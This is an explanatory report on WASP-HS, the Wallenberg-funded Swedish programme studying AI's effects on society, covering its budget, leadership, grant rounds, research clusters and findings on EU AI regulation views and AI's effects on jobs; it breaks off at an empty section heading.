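# WASP-HS: the Wallenberg programme on AI's effects on humanity and society

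## What is WASP-HS, who pays for it and who runs it?

WASP-HS is a Swedish research programme on how artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems affect people and society. Its full name is the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program – Humanity and Society. It mainly supports scholars in the humanities and social sciences, some of whom work alongside computer scientists. The money comes from charitable foundations of the Wallenberg family, which has large holdings in Swedish industry. Umeå University, in northern Sweden, hosts the programme. It started in June 2019 and has a budget of SEK 765 million (roughly €70 million) until 2031. About 250 researchers and doctoral students take part.

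WASP-HS takes its name from an older programme, WASP, which began in 2015 and funds technical research on AI, software and autonomous systems, meaning machines such as self-driving vehicles that act with little human control. Ever since the decision to launch WASP, people had discussed studying the human side of the change these technologies would bring, according to *WASP–HS*, an undated profile of the programme by the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. About four years later, in March 2019, WASP's *Sweden steps up on societal impacts of AI* announced that one foundation meant to invest "at least SEK 300 million" in research on the ethics, economics and law of AI and on its social consequences, including its effects on the labour market.

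By the formal launch on 4 June, a second foundation had joined and the funding had more than doubled. Peter Wallenberg Jr, who chairs the first foundation, gave the reason in the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Wallenberg Foundations Launch Initiative for Humanistic and Social Scientific Research in AI* (2019). He said the family's largest foundation had already put SEK 3 billion into WASP, but "new technology also changes the daily lives of many people". Christofer Edling, the sociologist who later became the programme's director, has remarked on how early the foundations saw the need. They fund his programme, but the launch did come more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

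### The three foundations

"The Wallenberg Foundations" is a collective name for 16 non-profit foundations. Three are relevant here, and they support different fields, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *The Wallenberg Foundations award SEK 2.5 billion to a research program* (November 2026). The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW) supports natural science, technology and medicine, and is the main funder of WASP. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation (MMW) mainly supports social science, and the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation (MAW) mainly supports the humanities.

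The three foundations differ greatly in size. KAW awarded more than SEK 2.5 billion in 2025. In 2024 MMW awarded SEK 257 million, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *Grants*, and MAW awarded SEK 176 million, according to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Grants*. WASP-HS is therefore a much larger commitment for the two smaller foundations than it would be for KAW. If they cover its whole cost, it takes up about a seventh of what they award in a year.

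It is not clear whether MMW and MAW carry the whole cost. They were the only funders at the launch, and both still describe WASP-HS as their joint investment. Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program* lists KAW as a third funder but gives no amount, while WASP attributes the original sum to MMW alone. The foundations' descriptions do not give a split. The best evidence is the 2020 round of project grants, in which MMW paid for ten projects and MAW for two, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social science projects in AI and autonomous systems*. MMW also committed itself first, so it probably bears the larger share. A contribution from KAW would be plausible, since it is one of three funders of the Wallenberg Initiative for Social Sciences and Humanities, a much larger programme announced in November 2026. But it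 is not known whether KAW has a separate share in WASP-HS, or how large that share would be.

### How large the budget is

Published sources give at least three totals for the budget. The launch figure was "up to SEK 660 million" over ten years, which WASP gives as 2019–2028. *WASP-ED to Make Swedish Universities at the Forefront of AI Education* (Nordin, 2022) still gave that figure in January 2022. MMW and MAW both put their joint investment at SEK 720 million over ten years in their accounts of their 2024 grants. MMW's profile of the programme gives SEK 765 million for 2019–2031, which is the figure to use because it is the only one that covers the longer period.

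No dated announcement of either increase was found, nor any stated reason. MAW lists "continued funding" for WASP-HS among its 2024 awards, so the foundations may have agreed on an extension that year. The SEK 45 million difference between the two later totals could be extra funding for the added years, KAW's share, or only a difference in bookkeeping.

The extension made the programme 30 per cent longer but increased its funding by only 16 per cent, before any allowance for inflation. The original plan came to SEK 66 million a year, whereas SEK 765 million spread over the thirteen calendar years from 2019 to 2031 comes to about 59 million a year. Funding in the later years could be much lower than that average. If the SEK 720 million belongs to the first ten years, only 45 million remains for the last three, or 15 million a year, though the two totals may not be directly comparable.

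WASP puts its total funding at SEK 7.2 billion from 2015 until at least 2034. Over twenty years, that is SEK 360 million a year, six times the yearly average of WASP-HS. This slightly overstates the difference, because the total includes SEK 1 billion in co-funding from universities and industry. KAW's SEK 6.2 billion alone averages SEK 310 million a year, still more than five times the WASP-HS figure.

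The funding gap between WASP and WASP-HS has also widened. WASP began with SEK 1.8 billion, of which the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW) gave 1.3 billion, according to its *SEK 1.8 billion for research into autonomous systems and software development*. KAW's commitment had reached SEK 3 billion by the time WASP-HS was launched, and WASP put it at 4.9 billion when KAW extended the programme to 2031. In June 2019 the foundations were promising 22 kronor to the study of AI's effects for every 100 that KAW was giving to WASP. The figure is now about 12, because funding for WASP grew much faster than funding for WASP-HS.

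WASP-HS is much smaller than WASP but seems to have only somewhat less money per researcher. Loutfi (2026), in *Summer letter from WASP program director*, counts nearly 1,300 researchers in WASP, about 488 of them active doctoral students. Dividing each programme's average yearly funding by its headcount gives about SEK 280,000 per person in WASP and SEK 235,000 in WASP-HS. Both figures are rough, since many of these people draw part of their pay from elsewhere and the two programmes may not count their members in the same way.

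### Host, chair and directors

Umeå University runs the programme office and coordinates the work, although the projects are spread across Sweden. One of the main reasons for choosing Umeå was Virginia Dignum, the university's professor of social and ethical artificial intelligence, who became the programme's first director. She was also one of the first professors recruited to Sweden by WASP, the sister programme on technology. At the time she was one of 52 experts advising on Europe's AI strategy. She told the launch audience that the programme would examine, among other things, how to design AI systems that do not clash with human values.

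Kerstin Sahlin, an organisational researcher and professor at Uppsala University, has chaired WASP-HS since 2019. She came with long experience of research administration: she had been deputy vice chancellor of Uppsala and had then held a senior post for the humanities and social sciences at the Swedish Research Council, a state funder. (Umeå University (2019), in its version of the launch announcement, calls her "scientific director", which seems to be a slip, as the foundations give that title to Dignum.)

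A management team under the chair runs and develops the programme. Lund University's *Management Team WASP-HS, appointed member 2019-2024* lists the first team as Dignum (chair), Christian Balkenius, Ingar Brinck, Francis Lee, Anna-Sara Lind and Helena Lindgren.

Dignum no longer leads WASP-HS. Umeå University's page, last updated on 25 March 2025, lists Edling, professor of sociology at Lund University, as director and Lindgren, a professor at Umeå who works between AI, interaction design and cognitive science, as co-director. There is no public explanation for the change, but it looks like an ordinary handover, since the first team's term ran to 2024 and a new director was in place by early 2025. No later source points to another change.

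The directorship passed from an AI specialist at the host university to a social scientist from outside it, while Lindgren kept a link to both Umeå and the first team. Lund University's *Professor Christofer Edling member of the new government advisory committee* reports that the Swedish government appointed Edling, then dean of social sciences at Lund, to a committee advising it on its next research bill.

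### What "independent of WASP" means

The foundations and both programmes describe WASP-HS as independent of WASP, which calls it "independent and parallel". It is administratively independent, with its own chair, director, office, calls for proposals and, at least at the start, funders. Dignum said in 2019 that WASP-HS would carry out its own studies of how technology affects business and society, and would work with WASP in areas including doctoral training.

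Mille Millnert, who chaired WASP's board in 2019, welcomed the new programme because WASP's doctoral students would learn how their technical projects relate to social science and the humanities. The two programmes later cooperated on teaching more generally, and in December 2021 MMW gave them SEK 18.6 million to develop WASP-ED, a national programme for AI education.

Lindgren, the co-director of WASP-HS, also chairs the group that manages AI research within WASP. In March 2026 WASP opened registration for a joint conference of WASP, WASP-HS and KAW's programme for data-driven life science, held on 7 and 8 May.

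WASP and WASP-HS opened their first joint call for research projects in April 2026, almost seven years after WASP-HS was launched and long after the two programmes had begun teaching together. The foundations had earmarked money for the call. Under the terms in WASP (2026), each project needs one applicant from each programme. A project can place a social scientist or humanist in a WASP research group to study the consequences of what the group builds, or place a WASP researcher in a WASP-HS group to develop AI methods for social science. Two to four projects were to share SEK 8 million and start in November 2026.

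The call is small, and most of its money comes from the technical side. WASP provides up to SEK 6 million, which can only pay for postdoctoral researchers in existing WASP groups. WASP-HS provides up to SEK 2 million, which can pay for its own researchers' time. This difference is partly because a full-time postdoc costs more than part of a professor's salary. Even so, WASP-HS is committing only about a quarter of one per cent of its total budget. For most of WASP-HS's existence, the two have been separate programmes that train students together, and their spending gives little support to the fear that WASP might absorb the smaller programme.

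### The donors' other interests

WASP-HS is independent of WASP, but the Wallenberg foundations pay for both. Research Professional News calls the Wallenbergs Sweden's "leading industrial and financial family" in *WASP programme success means funds will be extended into 2029*. The foundations' grants come from company returns. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation puts its assets at SEK 303 billion. The foundations' largest assets are a stake in Investor, a listed industrial holding company, and full ownership of Wallenberg Investments, a private one. Through Wallenberg Investments, the three largest foundations own FAM, whose main holdings include the bearing maker SKF and the forestry company Stora Enso, according to Wallenberg Investments' *To develop and simplify the Foundations' ownership governance and capital management*.

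WASP-HS funds research on topics such as algorithms in the workplace and consumers' trust in AI. Firms of this kind have a stake in both. The foundations have more to give away if automation raises the firms' profits, and may have less if research leads to stricter rules on automation. Even without suppressing any findings, a funder can shape a field by choosing the topics in a call and the people who run the programme, and applicants can guess what will please the funder.

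WASP's ties to industry are open and intended, since cooperation with Swedish companies is part of its purpose. WASP's *Board of Directors* includes executives of the telecoms company Ericsson, the bank SEB and the defence company Saab, and Investor is a major shareholder in all three. Pontus de Laval, whom WASP appointed chair in 2023, had been Saab's chief technology officer and was a senior adviser to KAW. Nordic Life Science's *New leadership for the Wallenberg Foundations* reported that his successor, Anders Ynnerman, became KAW's deputy executive director.

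The daily management of WASP-HS looks different. Sahlin, Dignum, Edling and Lindgren are all university professors, and the researchers work at many universities rather than in an institute that the donors own. The themes that the foundations announced in 2019 included labour-market and legal effects, where research could easily produce results that employers would not welcome. When the first projects received their grants later that year, Peter Wallenberg Jr said that researchers should study negative effects as well as positive ones. He added, in the statement that Linköping University (2019) published in Swedish, that studying benefits and dangers could help people feel more secure about the new technology. Most researchers would share this mild hope, but it is still a hope about where the research will lead.

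The separation is weaker higher up. Wallenberg chairs both KAW and the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation (MMW), so a member of the family heads the foundation that has paid for most of the projects in at least one round. Under MMW's ordinary grant rules, its own board decides on grants, and grantees must publish their research. The duty to publish is a real protection because outsiders can check finished studies for signs of deference, but they can't do the same for proposals that the board rejected or that researchers thought not worth submitting.

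## What has the money been spent on, and where?

Most of the disclosed WASP-HS spending was awarded in three rounds of research grants. In 2019 and 2020 the foundations funded 28 projects, each under one principal investigator. In 2025 the programme chose five research clusters, much larger groups spanning several universities. The three rounds total about SEK 308 million. That is 40 per cent of the SEK 765 million budget if all of the money counts towards it, which is not certain. WASP-HS also supports doctoral training, guest professors, new research groups and stays abroad, but most of these costs are not public.

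### The 28 projects

The first awards came on 12 September 2019, a hundred days after the launch. Sixteen projects received SEK 6 million each over five years, or SEK 96 million in all, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *Funding granted to 16 projects in AI and autonomous systems* (2019). Researchers had probably started applying before the programme formally existed, since a hundred days is very little time to write, review and select proposals.

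The subjects ranged widely. Oskar Nordström Skans, an economist at Uppsala University, was to study what happens in the labour market when firms adopt AI. Ericka Johnson's project at Linköping was on the ethics of caring robots, and Morten Fjeld's at Chalmers University of Technology was on the design of "social drones". Valentin Jeutner at Lund received a grant to study the legal significance of quantum computing, a subject that has little to do with AI.

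SEK 1.2 million a year pays for roughly one full-time researcher and some of a professor's time. Uppsala University's *Artificial intelligence, democracy and human dignity* lists eight people, all at Uppsala, on one of these projects, which ran from 2020 to 2024. Most of them must therefore have worked on it part-time or had other funding.

In December 2020 another 12 projects shared SEK 69.8 million. Ten in social science received SEK 6 million each from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation (MMW), and two in the humanities received SEK 4.9 million each from its sister foundation, the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation (MAW). The grants ran for three, four or five years, so some teams had much more to spend each year than others. At Stockholm University, Jonas Tallberg's project on the global governance of AI had SEK 2 million a year for three years, while Barry Brown's study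 of self-driving vehicles had SEK 1.2 million a year for five.

The humanities received little of the money, even though the programme's original name included the word "humanities". The two MAW grants make up 6 per cent of the money in the first two rounds, and one of them went to a technical university for work on robots in teaching. Counting by foundation understates the humanities' share somewhat, since MMW also paid for several projects on ethics.

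The 28 projects went to eleven institutions:

| Host | 2019 | 2020 | Total | SEK million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala University | 4 | 2 | 6 | 34.9 |
| Lund University | 3 | 1 | 4 | 24.0 |
| KTH Royal Institute of Technology | 1 | 3 | 4 | 22.9 |
| Umeå University | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18.0 |
| Stockholm University | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18.0 |
| University of Gothenburg | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12.0 |
| Linköping University | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12.0 |
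| Chalmers University of Technology | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Karlstad University | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Institute for Futures Studies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Stockholm School of Economics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |

Umeå hosts the programme but received only three of the projects and 11 per cent of the money, while Uppsala received six projects. Half of the projects went to Uppsala, Lund and KTH. Karlstad was the only one of Sweden's smaller regional universities to receive a project.

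### The five clusters

WASP-HS seems not to have held another round of project grants until 2025, when it awarded SEK 142.3 million over five years to five research clusters. Two Uppsala University articles cover the awards. *Anna Foka leads new research cluster on AI and cultural heritage* (2025) gives the exact sum, and *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI's societal impact* describes what each cluster will study.

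Two of the clusters are led from Uppsala. Nordström Skans heads "AI, Structural Change, and the Future of Work", which continues the subject of his 2019 grant on a larger scale. It will examine how employees fare when software takes over some of their tasks and when employers use AI to recruit and manage them, and how Sweden should design retraining as a result. Anna Foka, a professor of digital humanities who held one of the two MAW grants, leads "AI Futures of Culture and Memory". It deals with AI's effects on cultural heritage, authorship and collective memory, and its partners are Chalmers, KTH, Umeå and Linnaeus University, according to Umeå University's *AI and cultural memory in focus for new research cluster* (2025). The cluster also plans exhibitions and performances.

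Umeå leads "AI, Power, and Politics", on how AI affects the spread of information, government and the balance of power between states. Örebro University leads "The Rule of AI", on how states regulate AI and how regulators and firms use AI to apply rules or comply with them. Södertörn University in Stockholm coordinates the fifth cluster, "The AI Welfare State". Neither Örebro nor Södertörn had hosted any of the 28 projects. Uppsala has researchers in all five clusters.

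The AI Welfare State received SEK 25.7 million from 1 September 2025 (Lönnqvist, 2025, *The AI Welfare State*). Its three leaders are Anne Kaun in media studies at Södertörn, Malin Rönnblom in political science at Karlstad, and Stefan Larsson, who studies technology and social change at Lund. It also includes researchers at four other universities. The team will mainly study national agencies, through interviews, observation and surveys of the systems in use, and a group of outside partners is attached to the work.

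Karlstad University's *Research cluster The AI Welfare State* divides the cluster's research into three streams. They cover "imaginaries", the shared ideas people have of what AI will do for the welfare state, how the technology is governed, and what happens when staff and citizens use it. Their common theme is vulnerability, or how AI can make a welfare system and the people who depend on it easier to harm, for example through biased decisions, leaks of private data, or dependence on foreign infrastructure. The grant pays for doctoral students, postdocs and guest researchers.

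An average cluster receives SEK 28 million, almost five times as much as an average project, but the money has to be shared more widely. If the seven universities in The AI Welfare State split its grant equally, each would get about SEK 3.7 million over five years, less than any of the 28 projects received. A cluster can still do things that separate projects of that size could not, such as compare many agencies using the same methods or train a group of doctoral students together. Larsson hopes to build a "critical mass" of researchers.

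The change also makes it harder for junior researchers to pursue unusual ideas. With 28 grants, the foundations could back 28 people's ideas, and they listed five of the project leaders simply as "Dr", below the rank of associate professor. Now five leadership teams decide what most of the new money is for, and junior researchers have to fit their ideas into those teams' plans. Many of the early projects concerned particular machines, such as drones, robots and self-driving vehicles, whereas the clusters are organised around institutions such as the labour market, the welfare state and the law. A second study of quantum law would have no obvious place in them.

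### The graduate school

Doctoral students in Sweden normally hold a paid post at the university that awards their degree. Students seem to enter the WASP-HS graduate school mainly by getting such a post in a funded project. For example, Lagerkvist's *PhD Student Position MCS Uppsala University* advertised a doctoral post in media and communication studies within a project headed by a WASP-HS guest professor.

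The school adds training that a single department could not easily offer. It takes students in cohorts and puts people from different disciplines into teams to work on real problems, according to Umeå University's *WASP-HS Graduate School*. In 2025, WASP and WASP-HS held a joint summer school on resilience and regulation.

Other doctoral students can join as affiliates. Lee (2025), in *Affiliated PhD students with WASP-HS*, invited anyone in Sweden doing a doctorate on AI and society to apply. Affiliates can take the school's courses, attend its summer schools and conferences, and apply for money to study abroad. Their posts presumably have other funding, so the programme can reach more people cheaply.

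The school originally aimed for up to 70 doctoral students and now has about 100. It is unclear whether the 100 includes affiliates. If it does, funded posts may have grown much less than membership.

One of WASP-HS's stated aims is to build expertise, but it does not appear to have published how many of its students have graduated. The first should have finished around 2024, since Umeå University lists two doctoral projects that began in the first half of 2020 and were due to last four years.

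### Guest professors and new research groups

At the launch, the foundations planned to support twelve visiting professors. WASP-HS named six in 2022, each with up to SEK 8.5 million for five years from January 2023, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG academic is one of six guest professors at a leading European initiative* (2022). The total is at most SEK 51 million. No later group is known, though the clusters have their own guest posts.

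The guest professor grants work more like project grants with a leader from abroad than like funding for a visit. Sarah Cook, a professor of museum studies at Glasgow, became guest professor at Umeå for a project on art and AI. Her grant also covers two postdocs and part of the working time of local collaborators, including a museum curator. The team planned to commission and exhibit new works of art.

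At Uppsala, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh leads "AI Design Futures", a study of how algorithms shape people's ideas of the future and how those ideas affect the design of AI. The project runs until December 2027, according to Uppsala University's *AI Design Futures*. Two Uppsala colleagues on his team, Amanda Lagerkvist and Magnus Strand, had already received their own project grants, according to Uppsala University's *Mark Coeckelbergh WASP-HS guest professor in Uppsala* (2023) and the earlier lists of awards.

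Sofia Ranchordás, professor of administrative law at Tilburg in the Netherlands, received SEK 8.5 million for a project at Lund called "Vulnerability in the Automated State". Judging by the sum, she appears to have been one of the six. Her team planned to interview public authorities, ombudsmen and charities to find out which groups are most at risk as the state automates its work, and then propose regulatory changes, according to Lund University's *New visiting professor to lead social science AI project*. The AI Welfare State, in which Lund is also a partner, covers a similar subject.

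Much less is known about the "at least ten" new research groups that the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation announced in 2019. The programme offers recruitment packages, which normally give a newly hired researcher money to build a group, but there seems to be no public list of who received them or how much they were worth. The packages may have funded some of the Umeå projects that appear in none of the announced rounds. One of these projects, on AI for health, autonomy and wellbeing, ran from February 2022 to February 2026, and another, on using machine learning to study cause and effect in large datasets, began in June 2022. The dates would fit recruitment packages, but Umeå University does not say what kind of grant paid for the projects.

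### Education, networks and the calls of 2026

Between funding projects in 2020 and clusters in 2025, the programme also funded teaching and contacts. The SEK 18.6 million for WASP-ED, the education programme shared with WASP, went to a team hosted by Linköping University and led by Fredrik Heintz, a professor of AI. Heintz told Linköping University (2021) that technical degrees already had many courses that included AI, but that there was "a lot less on the non-technical side". WASP-ED was meant to help universities add AI to the training of nurses, teachers, economists and others.

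In the spring of 2022, WASP-HS invited applications for NetX, a scheme for "networking excellence projects" in the humanities and social sciences. The deadline was 15 June, according to WASP (2022). The number of networks funded and the amounts they received are not public. Also in June, WASP-HS researchers were due to meet researchers from DDLS, KAW's programme for data-driven life science.

Four years later the contact with DDLS led to a call for proposals. SciLifeLab's *Research initiation grants for data-driven life sciences and society 2026* offers SEK 5–9 million in total for two to four projects on the human and social effects of AI and data-driven methods in biology and medicine. Applications closed on 4 November 2026, and decisions are due in early 2027. KAW pays for the whole call out of its gift to DDLS. This is at least one way KAW money reaches WASP-HS's field, and it may be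 part of why Umeå counts KAW among the programme's funders.

WASP-HS also has a scheme, starting in autumn 2026, that sends researchers with a recent Swedish doctorate to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI for one or two years. They receive about USD 70,000 a year, plus allowances for travel and family, according to NordMedia Network's *WASP-HS Postdoctoral Scholarships at Stanford University in collaboration with HAI*. Those who cannot find a post when they return can get funding for up to two years at a Swedish university.

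A smaller venture concerns AI's effects on scholarship. The Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's *Human Futures* (2026) announces three workshops, in Uppsala, Stellenbosch and Tokyo, where scholars will discuss how AI changes research and expertise. About thirty scholars were invited to the opening meeting in May 2026. The venture's budget is not public.

### How applications are judged

The 2026 joint call with WASP has the clearest published rules. Applicants submit a project plan of no more than three pages. Reviewers judge its scientific quality and novelty, its feasibility, the applicants' merits for their career stage, and its likely value to the two programmes. They also consider the mix of gender, career stage, region and topic across the chosen projects, according to WASP. So, in principle, a strong proposal can lose to a slightly weaker one on a less crowded topic.

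Only people affiliated with one of the two programmes can apply, but WASP-HS affiliation is easy to get because having spoken at one of its events can be enough. The DDLS call uses similar criteria and is open to anyone with a doctorate at a Swedish university. The best candidates for the Stanford scholarships also have an interview.

These calls are tiny compared with the three main rounds. No comparable criteria, reviewers' names or applicant numbers have turned up for those rounds, and without applicant numbers it is impossible to say how hard the grants were to win.

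More information would be useful because the circle of people involved is small. Four of the six members of the first management team (Christian Balkenius, Francis Lee, Anna-Sara Lind and Helena Lindgren) each led one of the 16 projects of 2019. The most likely explanation is harmless, since a new programme needs managers who know the field and its first grant holders are obvious candidates. MMW itself also made those awards. According to the 2025 announcements, however, WASP-HS chose the clusters, and earlier grant holders help lead at least three of the five. Outsiders cannot check how this competition was run, though experienced researchers would be expected to do well in any fair one.

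### The rest of the budget

The three main rounds, the guest professorships, WASP-ED and the programme's SEK 2 million share of the joint call with WASP add up to at most SEK 380 million, about half the budget. Some of the other half is probably still unspent, since the programme runs until 2031. The rest must cover the graduate school, the recruitment packages, NetX, scholarships, meetings and the office in Umeå.

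The graduate school is probably the largest of these. At a rough guess of SEK 750,000 per doctoral student per year, 70 students would cost SEK 210 million over four years. The school's own spending should be lower, because projects and clusters already pay for some of the students.

The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Wallenberg Foundations grants 2020* states that the two smaller foundations would give WASP-HS SEK 660 million and had awarded "additional funding of SEK 165 million to 28 projects". Read plainly, this means the early projects were never part of the programme's budget. MMW's announcements call the projects part of WASP-HS and mention the SEK 660 million alongside them, but do not say that the projects were paid for out of that sum. The word "additional" could be loose drafting in a short summary, but that summary is the only source that addresses the point directly,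 and its wording is consistent with the foundations having made those awards themselves.

If the current budget also excludes the 28 projects, the awards with known amounts account for only about SEK 214 million (28 per cent) of it, and the foundations' total commitment is about SEK 930 million.

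## What have the funded researchers found?

Researchers with WASP-HS grants have found that companies in the EU supported AI regulation in 2020, though less strongly than universities and charities did. Small Swedish firms that won a public grant to try AI later advertised more jobs but did not clearly employ more people. At Sweden's employment agency, caseworkers who overruled an algorithm did worse on average than the algorithm would have done alone. These studies are all statistical social science, which is only one part of what the programme funds.

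### Who wants strict rules for AI?

Jonas Tallberg's group at Stockholm University began by setting out what researchers should study. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) separates questions of fact, such as which international rules exist and whose interests shaped them, from questions of value, such as whether those rules are just and democratic. They described the existing rules as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no central institution like the World Trade Organization in trade.

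The article is mainly an agenda, but it includes a count of AI governance initiatives from a Council of Europe inventory. National authorities launched 154 between 2015 and 2021, while international organisations launched 166, overtaking them in 2020. The group said this growth occurred because AI's effects and the companies that develop it cross borders. However, the count gives a non-binding declaration the same weight as a law, so it cannot show that power has moved from states to international bodies.

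The group then examined what organisations wanted from the EU's AI Act, the most far-reaching of these efforts. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) draws on answers to a public consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. The preprint lists no funder, but its subject and lead author match the WASP-HS grant.

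The Commission received 1,216 responses. The researchers left out anonymous answers, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, and kept 505. About 40 per cent of these came from companies and business associations. Respondents had rated six concerns about AI from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"): danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, actions that nobody can explain, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. They had also rated six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and good training data. The researchers averaged each set of six to give every organisation one score for concern and one for support for strict rules. They then used regression to estimate the average for each type of organisation:

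| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted looser rules, but on average they still said regulation is important. Technology companies wanted about the same rules as other businesses and seemed somewhat less worried, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

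The averages hide differences between individual questions. Business scored 0.60 points lower than academic institutions on the worry that AI may act in ways nobody can explain, but only 0.24 lower on safety. Among the legal requirements, the gap was widest on human oversight (0.55) and narrowest on giving information about a system's purpose (0.23), which suggests that companies minded the information requirement much less than the oversight one.

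Tallberg and colleagues also expected business and other organisations to disagree more in countries with a strong AI industry, because companies there have more to gain from a European market, while NGOs and unions have seen more of the technology's drawbacks. The estimated gap in concern about AI grows from 0.3 points in a country at the bottom of a ten-point index of commercial AI strength to 0.9 at the top. They report the same pattern for regulation, but that result is not statistically significant in their main model, so only their claim about concern is secure.

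Another problem is that almost everyone answered near the top of the five-point scale, which makes it hard to distinguish an organisation that mildly favours a rule from one that would fight for it. Organisations also knew that the Commission would read their answers. A company can call human oversight "very important" and later lobby against a clause that makes it expensive. Tallberg and colleagues note that about 150 executives signed an open letter in June 2023 asking for a looser Act.

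The researchers checked whether the results depended on the many lobby groups based in Belgium, on differences between countries, or on leaving out organisations from outside the EU. The gap between business and other organisations remained each time. These checks make the comparison more reliable, but they cannot show whether organisations answered candidly or what those that did not take part would have wanted.

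The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Its questions were broad enough to cover later systems, but respondents were mostly thinking of AI that sorted, recognised or predicted things. The Act has since become law, so companies now have actual obligations to support or oppose. Business probably still wants looser rules than NGOs do, but the 2020 responses are a poor guide to how large that gap is today.

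### What does AI do to jobs?

Oskar Nordström Skans's 2019 project at Uppsala was meant to find out what happens to workers when their employers adopt AI. None of the published papers that Skans describes on his website is about this. Judging by their titles, neither are any of those listed in EconPapers' *Details about Oskar Nordström Skans*, which runs to February 2026. The closest is an introduction he wrote with two other economists to a 2022 journal issue on technology and the labour market. One reason may be that there was little adoption to study. In 2019, only about one in twenty Swedish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with about a quarter in 2024.

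Skans's new research cluster has more data to work with. It joins Uppsala, Mälardalen and Örebro universities and combines official registers with surveys and the text of job advertisements, according to Uppsala University's *AI, Structural Change, and the Future of Work*. Magnus Lodefalk, an economist at Örebro, has been one of the cluster's three leaders since September 2025. In November 2025 he and three colleagues published a study of firms and AI, in which he acknowledges a WASP-HS grant, but most of that work must have been done before the cluster began.

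*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) studied a scheme run by Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency. In 2019 and 2020, Vinnova offered small and medium-sized firms up to SEK 500,000 for a first AI project. The effects of AI are often hard to isolate because firms that adopt it tend to be larger and more productive than others and might have grown anyway. The economists therefore compared 53 private firms that won a grant with 137 that applied unsuccessfully, so that every firm in the study had wanted to try AI.

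The two groups still differed. Winners had more employees but advertised fewer jobs, an average of 1.7 in the year before applying, against 4.3 for the others. The economists dealt with this through a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. It gives more weight to unsuccessful firms whose earlier record resembles that of the winners, and to earlier years that resemble the later ones. The effect in any later year *t* is then

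effect = (*W*ₜ − *U*ₜ) − (*W*₀ − *U*₀)

where *W* is the winners' average, *U* is the weighted average of the unsuccessful firms, and 0 stands for the weighted years before the grant. In other words, the method takes the gap between the groups after the grant and subtracts the gap that was already there.

Five years after the award, winning firms were 24 percentage points more likely to advertise at least one job in a year, and they posted about five more advertisements each. Advertisements increased for white-collar jobs but not for blue-collar jobs. The estimated change in employment averaged 1.4 extra workers per firm, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and neither hiring nor departures changed significantly.

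Hellsten and colleagues think the firms wanted more skilled staff but couldn't find them. About half of Swedish firms report difficulty hiring. The economists found that winners increased their hiring more in regions where a larger share of vacancies led to a hire, which fits this explanation. But the difference between regions was not statistically significant for total employment.

The evidence on advertising is weaker than the 24-point figure suggests. The data end in 2024, so only firms that won in 2019 have a fifth year of data, and the estimate is based on only some of the 53 winners. Five extra advertisements is almost three times what the average winner had posted before applying. That is a surprisingly large effect for a one-off grant that would barely pay one employee for a year, and a few fast-growing firms could have produced much of it.

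Vinnova's reviewers looked for capable teams and promising projects, so they may have picked firms that were already about to expand. The weighting can match firms on their past but not on plans that only the reviewers saw. The economists answer a narrower objection, that Vinnova might have avoided projects likely to replace workers. They searched the proposals and found that about half of the winning projects mentioned automation, but that mentioning it made no difference to a firm's chances of winning.

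The study was also too small to rule out a modest gain or loss in employment. Some unsuccessful applicants probably adopted AI without a grant, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. The study is reasonable evidence that small subsidies for AI did not cause large job losses in the firms that received them, but much weaker evidence about AI and employment in general.

Most of the projects also used older kinds of AI. One firm added predictions of production delays to its planning software, and another built a bus-route scheduler that cut fuel use by 5 per cent. Chatbots that write text and code only began to spread near the end of the study, and they may affect office work differently.

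Newer evidence is less reassuring for young people. In Sweden, the largest relative fall in employment has been among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, according to an article in ProMarket. The main cause is slower hiring rather than more departures. Young women are more affected because many of them work in fields such as payroll and administration. The article compares this with an American study of about 62 million workers, in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI while senior employment hardly changed.

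A 2026 draft by Skans and L. Sokolow has similar findings. They use up-to-date Swedish registers to compare graduates from fields of education with different levels of exposure to AI. Skans reports that productivity has grown faster in exposed fields, but that graduates from those fields are doing worse in the labour market. Exposure is not the same as use, but the two economists found that it predicts both individuals' use of generative AI at work and firms' adoption of AI. Other causes are harder to rule out. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and may have hurt some of the same occupations.

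Hellsten and colleagues found no such effect on less experienced workers in the firms they studied. The results are compatible, because those firms were few and small and had mostly started with older AI. A decline among young people in some occupations can also be hidden in a firm's total or a national average. If I had to choose, I would give the newer evidence more weight as a guide to the coming years, because it covers the kind of AI that offices now use.

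Skans has also studied who suffers most from losing a job, though with money from other funders. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, used Swedish records of plant closures and found the largest earnings losses among workers who were already vulnerable. The closures were not specifically related to AI, but the finding suggests who would most need help if AI put many people out of work.

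### Do people improve on an algorithm's decisions?

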